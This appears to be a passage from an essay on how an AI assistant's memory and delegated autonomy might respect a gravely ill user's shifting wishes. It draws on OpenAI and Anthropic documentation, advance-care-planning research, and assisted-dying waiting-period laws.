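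According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though the summary may leave things out. They can sometimes see which memories contributed to a reply. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less, but doesn't delete the original. To remove a saved memory completely, users must delete both the memory and the chat it came from, and OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. Checking and deleting memories this way is a lot of work for someone who is very ill.

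Users can also choose a temporary chat, which creates no memories. This would suit the lawyer if she wants to complain about her life on a bad afternoon without changing next month's calendar, but not if she wants the assistant to remember that her priorities have changed.

On another help page, OpenAI states that ChatGPT is trained not to remember health details unless the user asks it to, though its help page on memory warns that sensitive information can still appear there if users share it. Leaving out health details protects the patient's privacy, but it could leave a note that she wants quiet days without recording that she was having chemotherapy when she said so. A reasonable compromise is to ask her whether to keep the reason and, unless she agrees, to add only the date and that the wish may be temporary. In the version of ChatGPT for healthcare organisations, the newest form of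 memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells staff not to enter patients' protected health information when they use it.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes that newer memory, which works in the background to rewrite what ChatGPT remembers. After a holiday, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays results from OpenAI's tests, in which ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025, and its long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. But these gains don't show that the software can detect when a wish for quiet has passed, because such a wish, unlike a trip, has no end date.

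Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes users' long-term interests more. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, and they want Claude to care that people who come to it for emotional support have other support too. If the lawyer talks to her assistant every evening instead of calling her sister, the assistant could gently encourage her to do both.

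"Long-term" is a difficult standard to apply to a patient who may have a few months to live. An assistant that encouraged her to keep her exercise plan for benefits she won't live to enjoy would be applying a healthy person's idea of flourishing. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are better evidence of the companies' aims than of what a patient will experience.

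### How clinicians and lawmakers confirm a wish

Doctors have long had to act on wishes that may have changed. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, argue that planning should mainly prepare patients and their representatives to make decisions when they arise, instead of fixing them years ahead. Patients are bad at predicting what they will want, and an instruction about one illness may not suit another. A woman with lung cancer who has refused a breathing machine might accept one for a few days if it could get her through a treatable heart problem.

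They propose three steps. First, the patient chooses someone to decide for her if she can't, which matters because up to 76% of patients are unable to take part in some or all of their decisions at the end of life. She then talks about the outcomes she hopes for and fears, and returns to the subject as her health changes. Finally, she says how much freedom her representative has to depart from her wishes, and whether any decisions should never be changed.

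Sudore and Fried's evidence supports their account of the problem better than their proposed solution, because they left it to later research to test whether these steps improve decisions. Fifteen years later, Murali and colleagues came to a similar view, that care planning should be ongoing preparation for making decisions in real time.

An assistant could use the third step almost unchanged by asking the lawyer which tasks it may handle without her and which it must never handle. OpenAI calls such an agreement a scope of autonomy. It covers the tasks the model may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and the points at which the model must stop and ask. The model may not go beyond it even when that seems to be in the user's interest. The scope also has a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope. For someone whose illness is changing quickly, a month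 might be a sensible limit.

Sudore and Fried also suggest questions to ask after a hospital stay, such as whether the experience changed what the patient would find unacceptable, and whether going through it again would be worth it. What people want just after a hospital stay may be temporary, so a review soon after discharge should lead to a tentative record and a second conversation some months later.

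Assisted-dying laws use waiting periods to confirm a patient's wish. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which voters approved in 1994, required a patient to ask for lethal medication twice, at least 15 days apart. Since 2020 the state has exempted patients who are likely to die before the wait is over. Canada's 2016 law set a reflection period of ten days. In 2021 parliament abolished it for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, but required assessments of everyone else to take at least 90 days, unless the person is about to lose the capacity to consent.

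These lawmakers treated delay as more harmful the less time a patient has left, and *B* plays the same role in the switching rule. But a fixed wait is a crude test of whether a wish will last. A dying patient's will to live can swing sharply within days, while an untreated depression can outlast 15 or even 90 days. Asking twice is more informative if the patient's pain, mood or treatment has changed in between, and an assistant that noted the circumstances of the first request can check whether any of these has changed.
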